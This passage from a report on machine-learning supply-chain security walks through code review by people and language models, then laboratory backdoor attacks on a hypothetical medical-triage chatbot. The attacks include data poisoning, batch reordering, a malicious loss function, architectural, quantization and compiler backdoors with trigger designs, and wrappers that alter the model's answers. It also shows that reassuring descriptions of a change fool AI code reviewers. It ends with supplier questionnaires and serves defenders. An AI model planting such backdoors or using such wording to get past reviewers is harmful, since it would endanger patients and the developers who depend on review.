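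The findings of Bosu and colleagues are more useful for deciding which changes to review closely. Experienced contributors wrote most of the vulnerable changes, but a change from a less experienced contributor was 1.8 to 24 times as likely to be vulnerable. The risk also rose with the number of changed lines. Bosu and colleagues recommend small changes and a dedicated security review team.

Static analysis tools, which search code for known patterns of error without running it, can help direct a reviewer's attention. *An Empirical Study of Static Analysis Tools for Secure Code Review* (Charoenwet, Thongtanunam and colleagues, 2024) tested such tools on 815 real changes that had contributed to vulnerabilities in C and C++ projects. A single tool could produce a warning in the vulnerable function for 52% of the changes. However, at least 76% of the warnings in vulnerable functions were unrelated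 to the vulnerability, and the tools missed 22% of the changes for lack of a suitable rule. An unrelated warning in the right function might still lead a reviewer to the real flaw.

### Changes made to look innocent

The flaws in these studies were accidental or modelled on common mistakes. An attacker, by contrast, can hide a flaw where reviewers rarely look, write a plausible description of the change, or first spend years earning the reviewers' trust, as happened with the xz backdoor.

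Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota studied this kind of deception on the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. They defined "hypocrite commits" as small changes that fix a minor problem while creating the conditions for a vulnerability. In 2020 they sent a few changes to kernel maintainers under false names. They said they had alerted the maintainers before anyone merged a flawed one.

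Accounts of the result differ. *When AI Agrees Too Much* (Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026) says that the changes partly bypassed review. The Linux Foundation's technical advisory board investigated the changes in 2021 and concluded that maintainers had rejected or ignored all the invalid ones. A handful of submissions is too few to estimate a detection rate, even if everyone agreed on how to count them.

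Maintainers objected that the researchers had experimented on people without their consent. Many of those people were volunteers, and the experiment took their time and put users at risk if a flawed change was accepted. The university's ethics board had decided that the project was not research on human subjects. In April 2021 Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, stopped accepting contributions from the university and began to remove earlier ones. Kernel developers then had to recheck more than 400 of the university's past changes, most of which were sound. The researchers apologised and withdrew their paper, which a leading security conference had already accepted.

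The affair made it hard to justify another secret test on a live project. Alexopoulos and colleagues ran their own experiments on private copies of software projects, using automated reviewers instead of people. Much of the recent evidence on disguised changes therefore concerns language models and may not apply to human reviewers.

### Language models as reviewers

AI reviewers have improved quickly. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Code Review* (Cihan, 2025) tested how well two models could judge whether short pieces of AI-written code were correct. Given a description of the task, GPT-4o was right 68.5% of the time and Gemini 2.0 Flash 63.9%.

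Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, set a harder test with real bugs from 98 open-source projects. They traced each bug to the pull request that introduced it, then gave an AI agent that request and a copy of the project from that time. They did not tell the agent that there was a bug. An agent succeeded if the known bug was among its five most important comments. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, found 47.7% of the bugs, and Claude Opus 5, from July, found 71.9% for about three dollars a review.

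The July model found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught and 64.2% of those they had missed. Half the bugs in the benchmark came from each group, so people and the model together would have caught 50% + 0.642 × 50%, or 82.1%. But the human share of 50% comes from how the researchers chose the bugs. The benchmark also leaves out flaws that nobody has discovered, so the true rates for both people and models could be lower.

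The agents did better when the bug was visible in the diff than when it depended on code elsewhere. Large changes and changes that mixed several kinds of file were harder. On two very large company repositories, performance fell by up to 25.5%, partly because more of the bugs required knowledge of the project. This matters for training code because a reviewer may need to know what the data contains to see that a filter removes the wrong records.

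Yang and colleagues' benchmark contains only accidental bugs. In *PRWeaver*, Wang, Cheng and Xie (2026) created 208 deliberate attacks on ten web software projects, checked that each attack worked, and split it into parts that looked harmless individually. They then presented every attack in four ways to six combinations of review tool and model.

| How the attack arrived | Weakest system | Strongest system |
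|---|---|---|
| All in one pull request | 42% | 79% |
| Spread over several pull requests | 47% | 79% |
| Spread out, with 16 genuine requests in between | 34% | 66% |
| Each part combined with a genuine improvement, under one plausible description | 29% | 69% |

Attacks were harder to find when they were surrounded by genuine changes, but not when they were split across pull requests. The genuine changes had a much larger effect when a tool reviewed the whole series at once. With 24 genuine changes in the series, three tools running the same model found 50% to 60% of the attacks when they reviewed each pull request separately, and 16% to 22% when they reviewed everything together. The triage company should therefore keep its pull requests small and review each one separately.

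Some failures were errors of judgement. One attack weakened a "trust this browser" feature so that a stolen login cookie would keep working after the owner changed the password. The AI reviewer described both altered settings correctly but took them for a deliberate compromise between security and convenience, and did not flag them. A person could easily make the same mistake with a training script, where a looser filter might be an attack or an attempt to keep more data.

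### False alarms

Detection rates mean little without the rate of false alarms, because a reviewer who rejects everything catches every attack. Neither of these benchmarks measures that rate. *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), another benchmark of accidental bugs, scores both the share of known defects an agent finds and the share of its comments that a developer could act on.

Estimates of the false alarm rate vary widely, partly because the test material contains errors. Jin and Chen found that models reject many more correct programs when asked to explain and fix the code as well as judge it. Farrag (2026) replicated this work in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* With the original scoring, the false rejection rate was 20.3%, compared with an average of 60.7% in the original results. Farrag also found that the original verification code had never run one benchmark's tests, and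 that 79 programs labelled correct were defective. With corrected labels, the rate fell to 5.9%, or 3.7% when the models gave only a verdict.

Security reviews of real files produce many more false alarms. Alexopoulos and colleagues showed six models 247 files with a known vulnerability and 250 files in which developers had fixed one. Given a neutral request, five of the models flagged at least 95% of the vulnerable files, but also at least 88% of the fixed ones. The researchers checked a sample of the alarms on fixed files and found that a quarter pointed to another real bug. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest share, at more than half, which implies that it still raised false alarms on over a third of the fixed files.

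The detection rates also overstated how often the models found the right flaw. Opus 4.5 flagged 95.7% of the vulnerable files but identified the actual vulnerability in only 54% of those, or about 52% of all the vulnerable files.

Results are similar for downloaded packages, which cross B2. *An Evaluation of Large Language Models for Detection of Malicious Python Packages* (2026) evaluates 13 models on 4,070 packages, 370 of them malicious. The models caught most of the malicious packages but often flagged safe ones. The paper recommends using the models to select packages for a person to examine.

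False alarms matter more when attacks are rare. Suppose 10 of 10,000 proposed changes are malicious, and an AI reviewer catches 70% of them and wrongly rejects 5.9% of the others. It would raise seven real alarms and about 589 false ones. An engineer who had dismissed 80 false alarms in a row might well dismiss the next alarm without reading it carefully.

### Whether the wording sways the verdict

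The description of a change can influence a model's review even when the code stays the same. In the experiment by Alexopoulos and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini flagged 97.2% of the vulnerable files after a neutral request, but only 3.6% when the request said the code was free of the vulnerability. Opus 4.5's rate fell much less, from 95.7% to 88.8%.

*Words Speak Louder Than Code* (Shahriar, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested subtler cues on eight models, using 435 vulnerable pieces of C and C++ code and a safe counterpart for each. When the request included a reminder that recognising safe code avoids unnecessary delays, the share of vulnerabilities the models caught was on average 25 percentage points lower than with a neutral request. A warning about the damage from a missed vulnerability had almost no effect.

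Mistral Small 3's detection rate was about 24 percentage points lower when the request credited the code to a principal security engineer instead of a new junior developer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught almost the same number of vulnerabilities in both cases, but 27 of its verdicts changed, 12 in one direction and 15 in the other.

More suspicious wording did not make the models better at telling vulnerable code from safe code. It led them to flag more of both, nearly equally, and about half the code they flagged was safe whatever the wording. Since half the code was vulnerable, flagging pieces at random would have done about as well. The 2013 experiment found some evidence of a similar effect in people, although the security request in the 2022 experiment may have had a different effect, because those reviewers had to point to the actual flaw. The researchers also limited the models' explanations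 to ten words, which may have hurt their reasoning.

Full review tools can inspect the rest of the project and are harder to mislead with crude reassurance. Alexopoulos and colleagues tried to get two such tools to approve changes that reintroduced 33 old vulnerabilities. Simple claims of expertise sometimes aroused suspicion, but carefully refined descriptions got 32 of the 33 approved. Hiding the descriptions, commit messages and comments let the tools detect every vulnerability they had missed because of the wording. A company could have one reviewer check the code alone, then have a second compare it with its stated purpose.

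### When AI writes most of the code

AI agents can produce code changes faster than people can read them. Yang and colleagues report that developers now spend more time reviewing code than writing it, and that human review is falling behind. According to an industry report cited by Alexopoulos and colleagues, one pull request in seven involved an AI review by late 2025.

*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) describes an experiment in which developers reviewed code with planted problems, starting from an automated review. They found no more of the planted problems than developers who worked without one, and they barely looked beyond what the automated review had listed. When the researchers supplied a review that already contained every planted problem, the developers usually kept them all. The AI reviewer was an older version of ChatGPT. A better one would find more problems, but people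 might still trust it too much to notice what it missed. Reviewers could avoid this by reading the code before seeing the AI's comments, though that would take longer.

*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that agents should replace human reviewers altogether. It acknowledges that a model may miss the kinds of vulnerability it tends to write, and may approve a change when an unsure person would speak up. To address this, it proposes requiring several independent agents to agree and using specialised models for security.

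There is little evidence yet on whether models from the same family share blind spots. In PRWeaver, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, wrote the attacks and was also the best at finding them. That is mildly reassuring, but the experiment was not designed to compare reviewers from the same model family with others. Using several agents also seems to add little for the extra cost. In tests by Yang and colleagues, it improved detection by 4.7% at more than five times the cost, while prompting one agent to explore more widely improved detection by up to 5.8% at about 10% more cost.

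Yang and colleagues found that human reviewers were better at spotting hard-to-maintain code, while agents were better at finding severe bugs. They recommend putting more human and automated effort into complex changes and giving agents written information about the project. For the triage company, that information could include which records the filters should remove and what share of the training data each source should supply.

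The company would also have to decide whether an AI reviewer's approval satisfies the merge rule at B3. If it does, and an agent also wrote the change, new training code that no one at the company has read could shape the chatbot's medical advice.

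## Laboratory attacks that show where a compromise is visible

Some compromises never appear in a diff, so code reviewers cannot see them. To find out where a compromise becomes visible, security researchers plant one at a chosen phase, finish building the model, and look for traces in the artifacts produced after that phase. Because they know what they planted, they can tell whether a particular check would have exposed it.

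Most of these experiments report the attack success rate, which is the share of inputs containing the trigger for which the model gives the attacker's chosen answer, and the loss of accuracy on ordinary inputs. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can measure only the loss of accuracy, so attackers try to keep it close to zero.

### A map of the pipeline

*ImpNet* (Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) maps the machine learning pipeline, marking 24 places where an attacker could insert a backdoor and 24 where a defender could look for one. The insertion points include the original data, the sampling of that data during training, the design of the model, quantization and the hardware. The observation points include the cleaned dataset, the trained weights, the compiler's source code and the final machine code. At the last observation point, the defender sees only the model's inputs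 and outputs. The map also shows where earlier attacks enter the pipeline and where a defender could detect each one.

The map divides the life cycle much more finely than the triage company's five boundaries do. Several insertion points lie inside a phase, where nobody is due to hand over or check anything. But the map leaves out the compiling of the training software, which Clifford and colleagues say an attacker could also target.

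### Poisoned training data

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) describes the best-known attack on training data. The researchers added a small picture of a yellow square, a bomb or a flower to photographs of American stop signs and labelled the results as speed limit signs. Models trained with these images misread more than 90% of stop signs that carried the trigger. Their average accuracy on clean images was between 87.1% and 90.2%, compared with 90.0% for a model trained without them. A buyer who had no such model for comparison would have little reason to suspect tampering. The researchers also stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office, and the model classified it as a speed limit sign with 95% confidence.

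In the triage example, this attack enters at B1. Neither code review nor a hash computed after the poisoning would detect it. A broker unaware of the poisoning can truthfully answer that it has found no tampering. Asking who can add records might reveal that the broker accepts them from strangers, but not that a stranger poisoned the set.

Reading a sample of the data could reveal an attack if the attacker poisons a large share of it. In a simpler experiment with handwritten digits, Gu and colleagues succeeded with backdoored images making up 10% of the training set. At that rate, the triage company's nurses would need to read only about 29 random messages for a 95% chance of seeing a poisoned one. But attackers can succeed with far fewer poisoned examples. *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2021) cites an attack that needed only about 50 changed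 labels.

The poison also leaves traces in the weights. Gu and colleagues found groups of neurons in the traffic sign model that became active only when the trigger was present. But they identified these neurons by comparing clean images with triggered ones, and a buyer has no triggered images.

The same backdoor can enter at B2 inside a downloaded model. When the researchers retrained the last layers of their American sign model to recognise Swedish signs, its accuracy was 74.9% on clean images and 61.6% on triggered ones. Strengthening the backdoor neurons 20-fold before release reduced accuracy to 45.1% on triggered images and 68.3% on clean ones.

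A hash at B2 would catch someone who swapped the model after publication, if users compared it. Gu and colleagues found 22 model pages with no hash in the Caffe Model Zoo, a popular model repository at the time. Another model's SHA-1 hash didn't match the file, and none of the 24 comments on its page mentioned the mismatch. The researchers suspected that the model's author had updated the model and forgotten to update the hash, but an attacker's file would have produced the same mismatch.

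### Clean data in a harmful order

An attacker can also leave every record intact and control when the model sees it. Training normally draws small random groups of examples, called batches, and adjusts the weights after each one. Let *L*ⱼ be the model's average error on batch *j*, ∇*L*ⱼ its gradient (the direction in which the error rises fastest), *H*ⱼ the matrix of its second derivatives, and *η* the size of each adjustment. Starting from weights *w*₁, training on *N* batches gives approximately

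*w*ₙ₊₁ ≈ *w*₁ − *η* Σⱼ ∇*L*ⱼ(*w*₁) + *η*² Σⱼ Σₖ₍ₖ₌₁…ⱼ₋₁₎ *H*ⱼ(*w*₁) ∇*L*ₖ(*w*₁)

where *n* stands for *N*. The first sum is the same in any order. The double sum depends on which batches came earlier, because each adjustment starts from weights that the earlier batches have already moved. An attacker who picks the order can push these effects in a chosen direction.

Shumailov and colleagues first degraded models by changing the order of the training data. Reordering intact batches reduced an image classifier's accuracy from 90.5% to about 79%, and regrouping the images within batches reduced it to close to random guessing. An ordinary accuracy test would detect either attack.

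Their backdoor is harder to notice. The attacker chooses clean images whose combined effect on the weights resembles that of a poisoned image. With access to the model, the best version reached a 91% success rate, compared with more than 99% for ordinary poisoning, and accuracy on clean images hardly changed. Without access, the rate was 68%. The 91% and 68% figures are for a trigger spread over the whole image. With a pattern of white lines, the success rate never exceeded 34%, so the attack is less dependable than poisoning.

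The harmful instructions could be in a package that crosses B2 or in the company's own data-loading code at B3. They could also be in the operating system, disk or storage service that feeds the training run, where no reviewer of training code would see them. The dataset still matches its hash, and the supplier can truthfully say that nobody altered a record.

The order-independent hash that Gan and Ghodsi use for datasets would also match for a shuffled set, as intended. It could expose the backdoor version of the attack, which repeats some images and leaves out others, if the company computed the hash over the records the model received. Shumailov and colleagues recommend that developers be able to show where the randomness behind their batches came from. A company that recorded the starting value of its random number generator could work out the correct order afterwards and compare it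 with the one used.

### A malicious loss function

During training, code called the loss function calculates how wrong each answer is, and the training program adjusts the weights to reduce that number. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020), in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, altered this code to copy training examples in memory, add a trigger to the copies, and include the model's error on them in the total. The poisoned copies existed only briefly, and the dataset on disk never changed. The attacker didn't need to see the data or the finished model, because the code balanced the normal task and the backdoor task by itself.

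On ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million labelled photographs, the resulting models labelled images containing the trigger as hens 99% of the time, while accuracy on ordinary images fell by at most 0.4 percentage points. In another experiment, closer to the triage chatbot, a model that judged whether film reviews were positive learned to treat any review mentioning the director Ed Wood as positive, with 98% success. Its accuracy on other reviews fell from 91.4% to 91.3%. A reviewer can activate this backdoor unknowingly by mentioning Wood, just as a patient might activate one in the chatbot by mentioning a brand of thermometer.

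Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov described manual code review as the only defence then available against malicious code in open-source machine learning frameworks. Automated tests in three popular repositories checked the shape of the loss function's output but not its value. The attack also uses extra time and memory, but these vary so much between machines that an engineer would need a reliable baseline to notice the increase.

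Code review at B3 is well placed to catch this attack because the new code appears in the diff, but nobody has measured how often it would. In the holiday-booking experiment, most reviewers given the unfamiliar flaw missed it at first, and a loss function can be much harder to follow. If the publisher released a package with the malicious code already in it, neither the company's diff nor the hash check at B2 would reveal the code.

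### An altered architecture

A model's architecture is the arrangement of its layers and the connections between them, which engineers usually write as code and often copy from public projects. *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack that added a connection carrying the original image past most of the network to a late layer. A fixed detector on this path checked the corner of the image for a small checkerboard. When it found one, it sent large values into the layer and spoiled the result.

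The detector contains no learned weights, so it remains even if a victim discards all the weights and trains the model again. After retraining on a set of celebrity photographs, the model identified every face as Will Smith when the image contained the checkerboard. The same retraining completely removed backdoors that existed only in the weights.

They also tried lighter retraining, adapting a model of German traffic signs to Belgian ones. A backdoor the attacker wrote directly into the weights vanished after one pass through the new data, a backdoor from poisoned data faded slowly, and only the architectural backdoor was unaffected. Whether the triage company's fine-tuning weakens a backdoor in its base model therefore depends on how the attacker inserted it.

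Because the attacker doesn't know what weights the victim will end up with, this version of the attack can make the model give wrong answers but can't choose which ones. It also needs a direct path from the input to the output, and a reviewer can reject any architecture that has one. This check works at B3, or at B2 if someone reads the copied model definition. Bober-Irizar and colleagues warn that a suspicious path would be much harder to see in a network designed by a search program, because those networks are irregular anyway.

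Testing of automated defences has lagged. The survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025) found no mainstream collection of models with the malicious parts marked in detail. Without one, it is hard to check whether a repair tool has removed the whole backdoor.

### A backdoor that quantization activates

Quantization rounds weights, so many slightly different models become the same quantized model. If a program rounds to whole numbers, 0.6 and 1.4 both become 1. An attacker can therefore find full-precision weights that behave well but round to weights that misbehave.

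*Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks* (2021) describes an attack that evades inspection of the model before quantization. The attacker trains a backdoored model, then retrains it until the backdoor no longer works at full precision but still works after the rounding that quantization applies. A buyer who scans the full-precision file finds nothing, quantizes it with a standard tool, and deploys a model with an active backdoor.

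*Qu-ANTI-zation* (2021) measured the change on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. At full precision, the trigger worked on 9% to 29% of images. After conversion to 4 bits, it worked on 96% to 100%, with no drop in accuracy. *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026) repeated this kind of attack at 8 bits and found success rates above 90%. It also extended the idea to low-rank compression, another way of shrinking a model, so avoiding quantization doesn't remove the danger.

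For the triage company, the backdoor would enter at B2 and become active at B4. An honest contractor would answer every question truthfully, sign its work and return exactly the file that a correct conversion should produce. A second contractor who rebuilt the quantized model would get the same file, bit for bit, because nobody tampered with the conversion.

The company can scan the quantized model as well as the original. The fine-tuning between B2 and B4 might also spoil the attack by changing the weights before they are rounded, but in these experiments the victim quantized the attacker's file without fine-tuning it first. An insider who altered the weights after fine-tuning would avoid that problem.

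### A backdoor from the compiler

Many companies compile a finished model, which means translating it into instructions for a particular kind of chip. Clifford and colleagues altered TVM, a widely used compiler for machine learning models, to insert a backdoor during this translation. The data, training code, architecture and weights were clean.

The added instructions check each input for the trigger. If they find it, they replace the model's answer with the attacker's; otherwise they leave it unchanged. The attack succeeded every time and caused no loss of accuracy. These results are not very surprising, because the backdoor is an ordinary programmed condition, whereas a model trained on poisoned data has to learn to recognise the trigger and can learn it badly.

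The trigger for images is a patch of 10 by 10 pixels, with three colour values per pixel. Each value must either equal a reference value or differ from it, according to a secret pattern. That gives 10 × 10 × 3 = 300 yes-or-no choices, so a defender would face 2³⁰⁰ possible patterns. A difference of one brightness step is enough, and a person can't see it.

The text trigger depends on the spacing between repeated words, such as "and". In the example, each of seven gaps can take one of nine lengths, so there are 9⁷, or about 4.8 million, possible patterns (22 bits). Clifford and colleagues searched Wikipedia for their pattern and found no match. A defender who knew the scheme could try all 4.8 million patterns with enough time, but could not feasibly do the same for the image version.

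A trigger this rare won't appear in tests or in patients' messages, so the attacker has to supply it. That suits someone who wants to get harmful text past a content filter. To harm the triage company's patients without supplying the trigger, the attacker would need a more common one, such as the thermometer brand, which testers would be more likely to find by chance.

The backdoor could reach the company in a downloaded compiler at B2 or in a compiled model from the contractor at B4. As with a quantized model, the company has no reference hash for the returned file. The contractor might honestly say that it changed only the format, because it doesn't know that its compiler is malicious.

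### Detection away from the point of entry

Clifford and colleagues claim that a defender can reliably detect some backdoors, including theirs, only at the stage where the attacker inserts them. Their inspection of a compiled version of BERT, a language model, offers some support. They studied the machine code with Ghidra, a tool for reconstructing programs, and found that the backdoor had added about 600 lines to one function of 12,000 lines. The whole program had tens of thousands of lines, and its overall structure looked the same.

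The extra code contained functions with revealing names, which someone who knew the attack might recognise. But an attacker who distributes compiled models could rename them, and 114 other functions in the file already lacked meaningful names. The backdoor is therefore visible in the machine code, but a defender would struggle to tell it from the thousands of lines around it.

This is evidence that current tools are inadequate. It doesn't prove that detection is impossible, so it is weaker than the theorem on undetectable backdoors in certain simple models. A defender with a clean copy of the same compiler could recompile the model and compare the two files, if compilation gives identical results each time.

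The claim also doesn't hold for every attack. A reviewer can still find an architectural backdoor in a model's definition long after the attacker put it there. A backdoor that quantization activates is easier to detect after B4 than at B2, where it entered. The experiments do support checking each artifact at more than one point, because a check made too early can fail as badly as one made too late.

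### Defences against the compiler attack

Clifford and colleagues considered several defences against their own attack:

- Auditing the compiler's source code can work if someone submits the malicious part to an open project as a new feature. A person would have to read it line by line, since the code contains no ordinary programming error for an automated tool to find. It doesn't help a user who receives only a finished compiler or model.
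- Signing doesn't stop the attack, because an honest publisher with a malicious compiler would sign the backdoored model.
- Running the model twice, once on the original input and once with a little random noise added, should break the trigger in one of the runs. If the two answers are completely different, the model is probably backdoored. This doubles the computing cost, and an attacker could design a trigger that survives the noise.
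- Compiling each layer separately would stop the compiler from connecting the input directly to the output. The attacker could respond by passing the trigger along from layer to layer.

The noise test suits images better than text. The triage company could reword a message and compare the advice, but it should expect false alarms, because uncompromised models also sometimes change their advice when the wording changes. Clifford and colleagues conclude that none of these defences is reliable. They urge users of safety-critical models to refuse precompiled models and proprietary compilers that nobody can verify.

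### Templates and settings outside the signature

Users usually reach a language model through a wrapper, a script that builds the prompt and formats the answer. The wrapper reads its options from a settings file. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (Arif, Lou and Zheng, August 2026) shows that an attacker can change what users see by altering these two files, without changing the model's weights.

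The wrapper contains a hidden marker, and the settings file contains two hashes. The wrapper changes the model's answer only if both hashes match. A scanner that examines either file alone can't detect this condition. In a triage product, such a wrapper could add "you can safely wait until tomorrow" to an answer that correctly told the patient to call an ambulance.

Arif and colleagues tested the attack on 15 models, using harmless changes such as an added banner. In the five main tests, the change was visible in 91% to 100% of answers. When the defender signed the model but not the wrapper and settings, it was still visible in 75% to 82%. That drop is odd, because a signature on the weights has no effect on a script that runs afterwards. They attribute such differences to formatting and filtering, and list partial signing as a defence that doesn't block the attack.

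Signing the whole bundle and checking the signature before use blocks this attack, because any change to the wrapper or settings breaks the signature. This follows from how signatures work, so it doesn't depend on the uneven measurements, but it assumes that the publisher signed a clean bundle. At B5, the triage company gets the same protection from a manifest that lists every file in the release, including the templates and settings.

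Arif and colleagues also propose checking the wrapper's hash while the service is running. Their method ignores spaces and comments so that harmless edits don't cause false alarms. But in Python, the spaces at the start of a line determine which condition it belongs to. Two wrappers that behave differently could therefore have the same hash, so hashing the exact file is safer.

The attack is also limited in practice because the wrapper needs the attacker's secret key wherever it runs, and someone who copies the files from a public page wouldn't have it. Simpler versions without a key also worked, but they could be found more easily by reading the files. A careful reviewer might spot the full version too, since a script that formats answers has little need to hash itself.

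### Which controls could reveal each attack

The table applies these results to the triage company. "Hash" includes signatures, and the entries in the last column hold if suppliers answer truthfully but know only about their own work.

| Attack | Boundary | Code review | Hash | Truthful questionnaire answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned data | B1, or B2 inside a base model | No | Only if the poisoning came after the reference hash | Could reveal that strangers can add records |
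| Reordered data | B2, B3, or inside the training phase | Yes, if the loading code is in the diff | No for the dataset; yes for a package altered after release | Could reveal that nobody records the order |
| Malicious loss function | B2 or B3 | Yes at B3; rarely at B2 | Only for a package altered after release | Could reveal that nobody reviews outside code |
| Altered architecture | B2 or B3 | Yes, if someone reads the model definition | Only if the change came after release | Could reveal that engineers copy unreviewed designs |
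| Backdoor activated by quantization | B2, active after B4 | No | Only if the change came after release | Could reveal that nobody scans the quantized model |
| Compiler backdoor | B2 or B4 | Only by reading the compiler's source | Only for a compiler or model altered after release | Could reveal that the supplier uses an unaudited compiler |
| Altered wrapper and settings | B2 or B5 | Possibly, if someone reads both files | Yes, if it covers both files and predates the change | Could reveal that the signature leaves them out |

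A "yes" in the table means that the evidence exists, but a reviewer could still miss it. None of these studies asked human reviewers to look for the planted backdoor. Most of the older studies used small image classifiers, so their success rates may not carry over to a large language model.

The success rates also apply only once an attacker has access to the data, code or compiler. Clifford and colleagues controlled their own copy of TVM, so their 100% success rate doesn't measure how hard it would be to get malicious code into other people's copies. Laboratory studies can't measure how often attackers try these attacks on real products, so a company can't use them to work out which of the seven it is most likely to face.

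## What supplier questionnaires ask and how far the answers can be trusted

The triage company can't learn from the delivered files how the broker gathered its messages or who at the contractor can open the weights file, so it has to ask. Questionnaires therefore matter most at B1, where the broker's working habits shape the data, and at B4, where the returned file has no reference hash.

### From the first question to the contract

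For the triage company, sending the form is only part of a longer procedure:

1. Rank suppliers by the harm a compromise could do. The quantization contractor can change the advice every patient gets, so it faces more questions than the firm that hosts the company's job adverts.
2. Choose questions about the artifact that crosses the boundary, and send each one to someone who knows the answer.
3. Ask for evidence with the answers, such as a log, a list of hashes or a dated test report.
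4. Score the answers and follow up the gaps.
5. Write the important promises into the contract.
6. Repeat every year, and whenever the supplier changes a tool or subcontractor.

An underwriter quoted in *The Data that Drives Cyber Insurance* (2020) said that an application form with too many questions is onerous, while one with too few "comes back to bite you".

How far the answers can be trusted also depends on who gives them. *A security self-assessment questionnaire for machine learning-based systems* (Patel, 2021) describes three forms from the security company F-Secure, each for different people. Managers, lawyers or risk specialists answer questions about the consequences of an attack. Data scientists and engineers cover weaknesses in the model's design and training, and people with security experience cover the defences. If the broker's sales team fills in all three, some of the answers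 will probably be guesses.

The company has the most influence over a supplier before it signs the contract. In a survey for the Cyentia Institute's *2024 State of Third-Party Risk Management* (2024), 49% of the teams that check suppliers could block a new supplier, but only 28% could end an existing contract over security concerns. The contract at B4 could require the contractor to name its conversion software, ask permission before using a subcontractor, report break-ins within two days and allow an inspection.

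Assessing a supplier is slow. ProcessUnity's *State of Third-Party Risk Assessments 2026* (2026) reports that 63% of organisations spend more than 40 hours of staff time on one assessment. Among organisations with over 10,000 employees, 64% need more than four months to finish one. A supplier's software or staff can change substantially in that time, so every answer should be dated.

### Questions in published forms

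CNCF's list has 27 questions about ordinary software, and a supplier can answer nearly all of them with yes or no. None mentions datasets or weights. *Risk Management Framework for Machine Learning Security* (Breier, Baldwin and colleagues, 2020) gives example questions on data collection, training and deployment.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire (AI-CAIQ) v1.1* (2026) is much longer. Each question belongs to a control, and the supplier has a separate space to justify the answer and provide evidence. The controls come from the alliance's AI Controls Matrix, which has 247 control objectives in 18 areas, according to Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance Into Assessment Framework* (2026).

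| Source | Question | What a bare "yes" leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| CNCF | "Do you enforce review and approval of contributions prior to merging?" | Whether administrators can override the rule |
| CNCF | "Do you produce verifiable, reproducible builds?" | Which products, and whether anyone outside has repeated a build |
| Breier and colleagues | "Were integrity checks on datasets performed?" | Which files, which check and what it found |
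| Cloud Security Alliance | "Are audit policies reviewed annually?" | Whether anyone follows the policies |

Some of the alliance's controls fit the triage company's boundaries closely. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) requires model providers to scan model files at every handover, compare hashes after the files change hands, and verify signatures whenever they load a model from storage. It also lists evidence for auditors to check, such as a documented reference hash for every released version. At B4, though, the contractor could satisfy the hash control by checking that the weights arrived intact and still introduce a problem during the conversion.

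A supplier can submit its completed form to the Cloud Security Alliance's public registry, which earns it a "Level 1" entry, according to the alliance's *Filling in the AI‑CAIQ* (2025). Publishing it saves the supplier from answering the same questions for every customer, but Level 1 is still a self-assessment.

*MLSMM* (Jedrzejewski, Fucci and Adamov, 2023) proposes graded answers instead of yes or no. Its Machine Learning Security Maturity Model has 19 practices, each with three levels. For model hardening, which means making a model more resistant to attack, a company reaches level 1 with occasional efforts, level 2 when it has a standard method for every model, and level 3 when hardening is a planned part of training. The paper contains no questions and leaves the questionnaire to future work, so a buyer would have to turn the levels into questions. The levels also measure how regularly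 a company does something, not how well it works, so a company could reach level 2 by using the same ineffective method on every model.

Open questions are harder to answer without knowing the subject. P-SSCRM, a framework for managing software supply chain risk, includes the question "How do you track the provenance of your AI models and data?" under *P.2.6 Confirm Integrity of AI model data*. A broker with no system for this would have to admit it or invent one. But somebody has to read the replies, and two suppliers' replies may be hard to compare.

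### Making an answer checkable

Suppose the triage company asks its broker, "Do you verify your datasets?" The broker could truthfully say yes if an employee once opened a file to see whether it loaded. A better version asks for facts that leave traces:

*For each file you will deliver, give its name, its SHA-256 hash and the date you computed the hash. State who checked the contents, on what date, how many records they read and what they found. List every person, company and automated process that could change the file before you computed the hash, including subcontractors.*

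The example answers below are invented, but they show what the company could do with each one.

| Part of the question | Example answer | How the company can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Which files? | Twelve files with one million messages | Count the files and messages on arrival |
| Which hash? | A SHA-256 hash for each file, computed on 9 March | Hash the delivered files and compare |
| Who checked, when and how? | Two named nurses read 3,000 random messages from 2 to 6 March and corrected 41 labels | Ask for the list of messages and have another nurse reread some |
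| Who had write access? | Six employees, a labelling company and its subcontractor | Compare the names with access logs and contracts |

The dates are consistent, because the nurses finished before the broker computed the hashes. If the broker had computed them on 1 March, the hashed files couldn't contain the corrected labels, and the company would know something was wrong before opening any of them.

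The third answer also shows how strong the check was. If an attacker had poisoned 100 of the million messages, a random sample of 3,000 would have had only about a 26% chance of including any of them. The triage company could not have learned any of this from the original "yes". The fourth answer may be the most useful, because the triage company might never have heard of the labelling company's subcontractor. It can now send the subcontractor a few questions too.

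At B4, the corresponding question would cover the hash of the weights the contractor received, the name and version of the conversion tool, the settings, the people with access to the machine, and the hash of the returned file. A second contractor could use these details to try to repeat the conversion. A NIST draft includes templates for documenting datasets and models, which the company could use instead of designing its own.

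### Scoring

Breier and colleagues combine answers with a weighted average. Each answer gets a score *s*ᵢ for how fully the supplier has implemented a practice, and a weight *w*ᵢ for how much that practice matters. If the weights add up to one, the total is

*S* = Σᵢ *w*ᵢ *s*ᵢ

Their framework uses separate weights for confidentiality (keeping information secret), integrity (preventing unauthorised changes) and availability (keeping the service running). The distinction matters at B1, since a broker can be good at keeping patient messages secret and bad at keeping false ones out. Take four invented answers, scored from 0 to 1:

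| Practice | Score | Equal weights | Weights for integrity |
|---|---|---|---|
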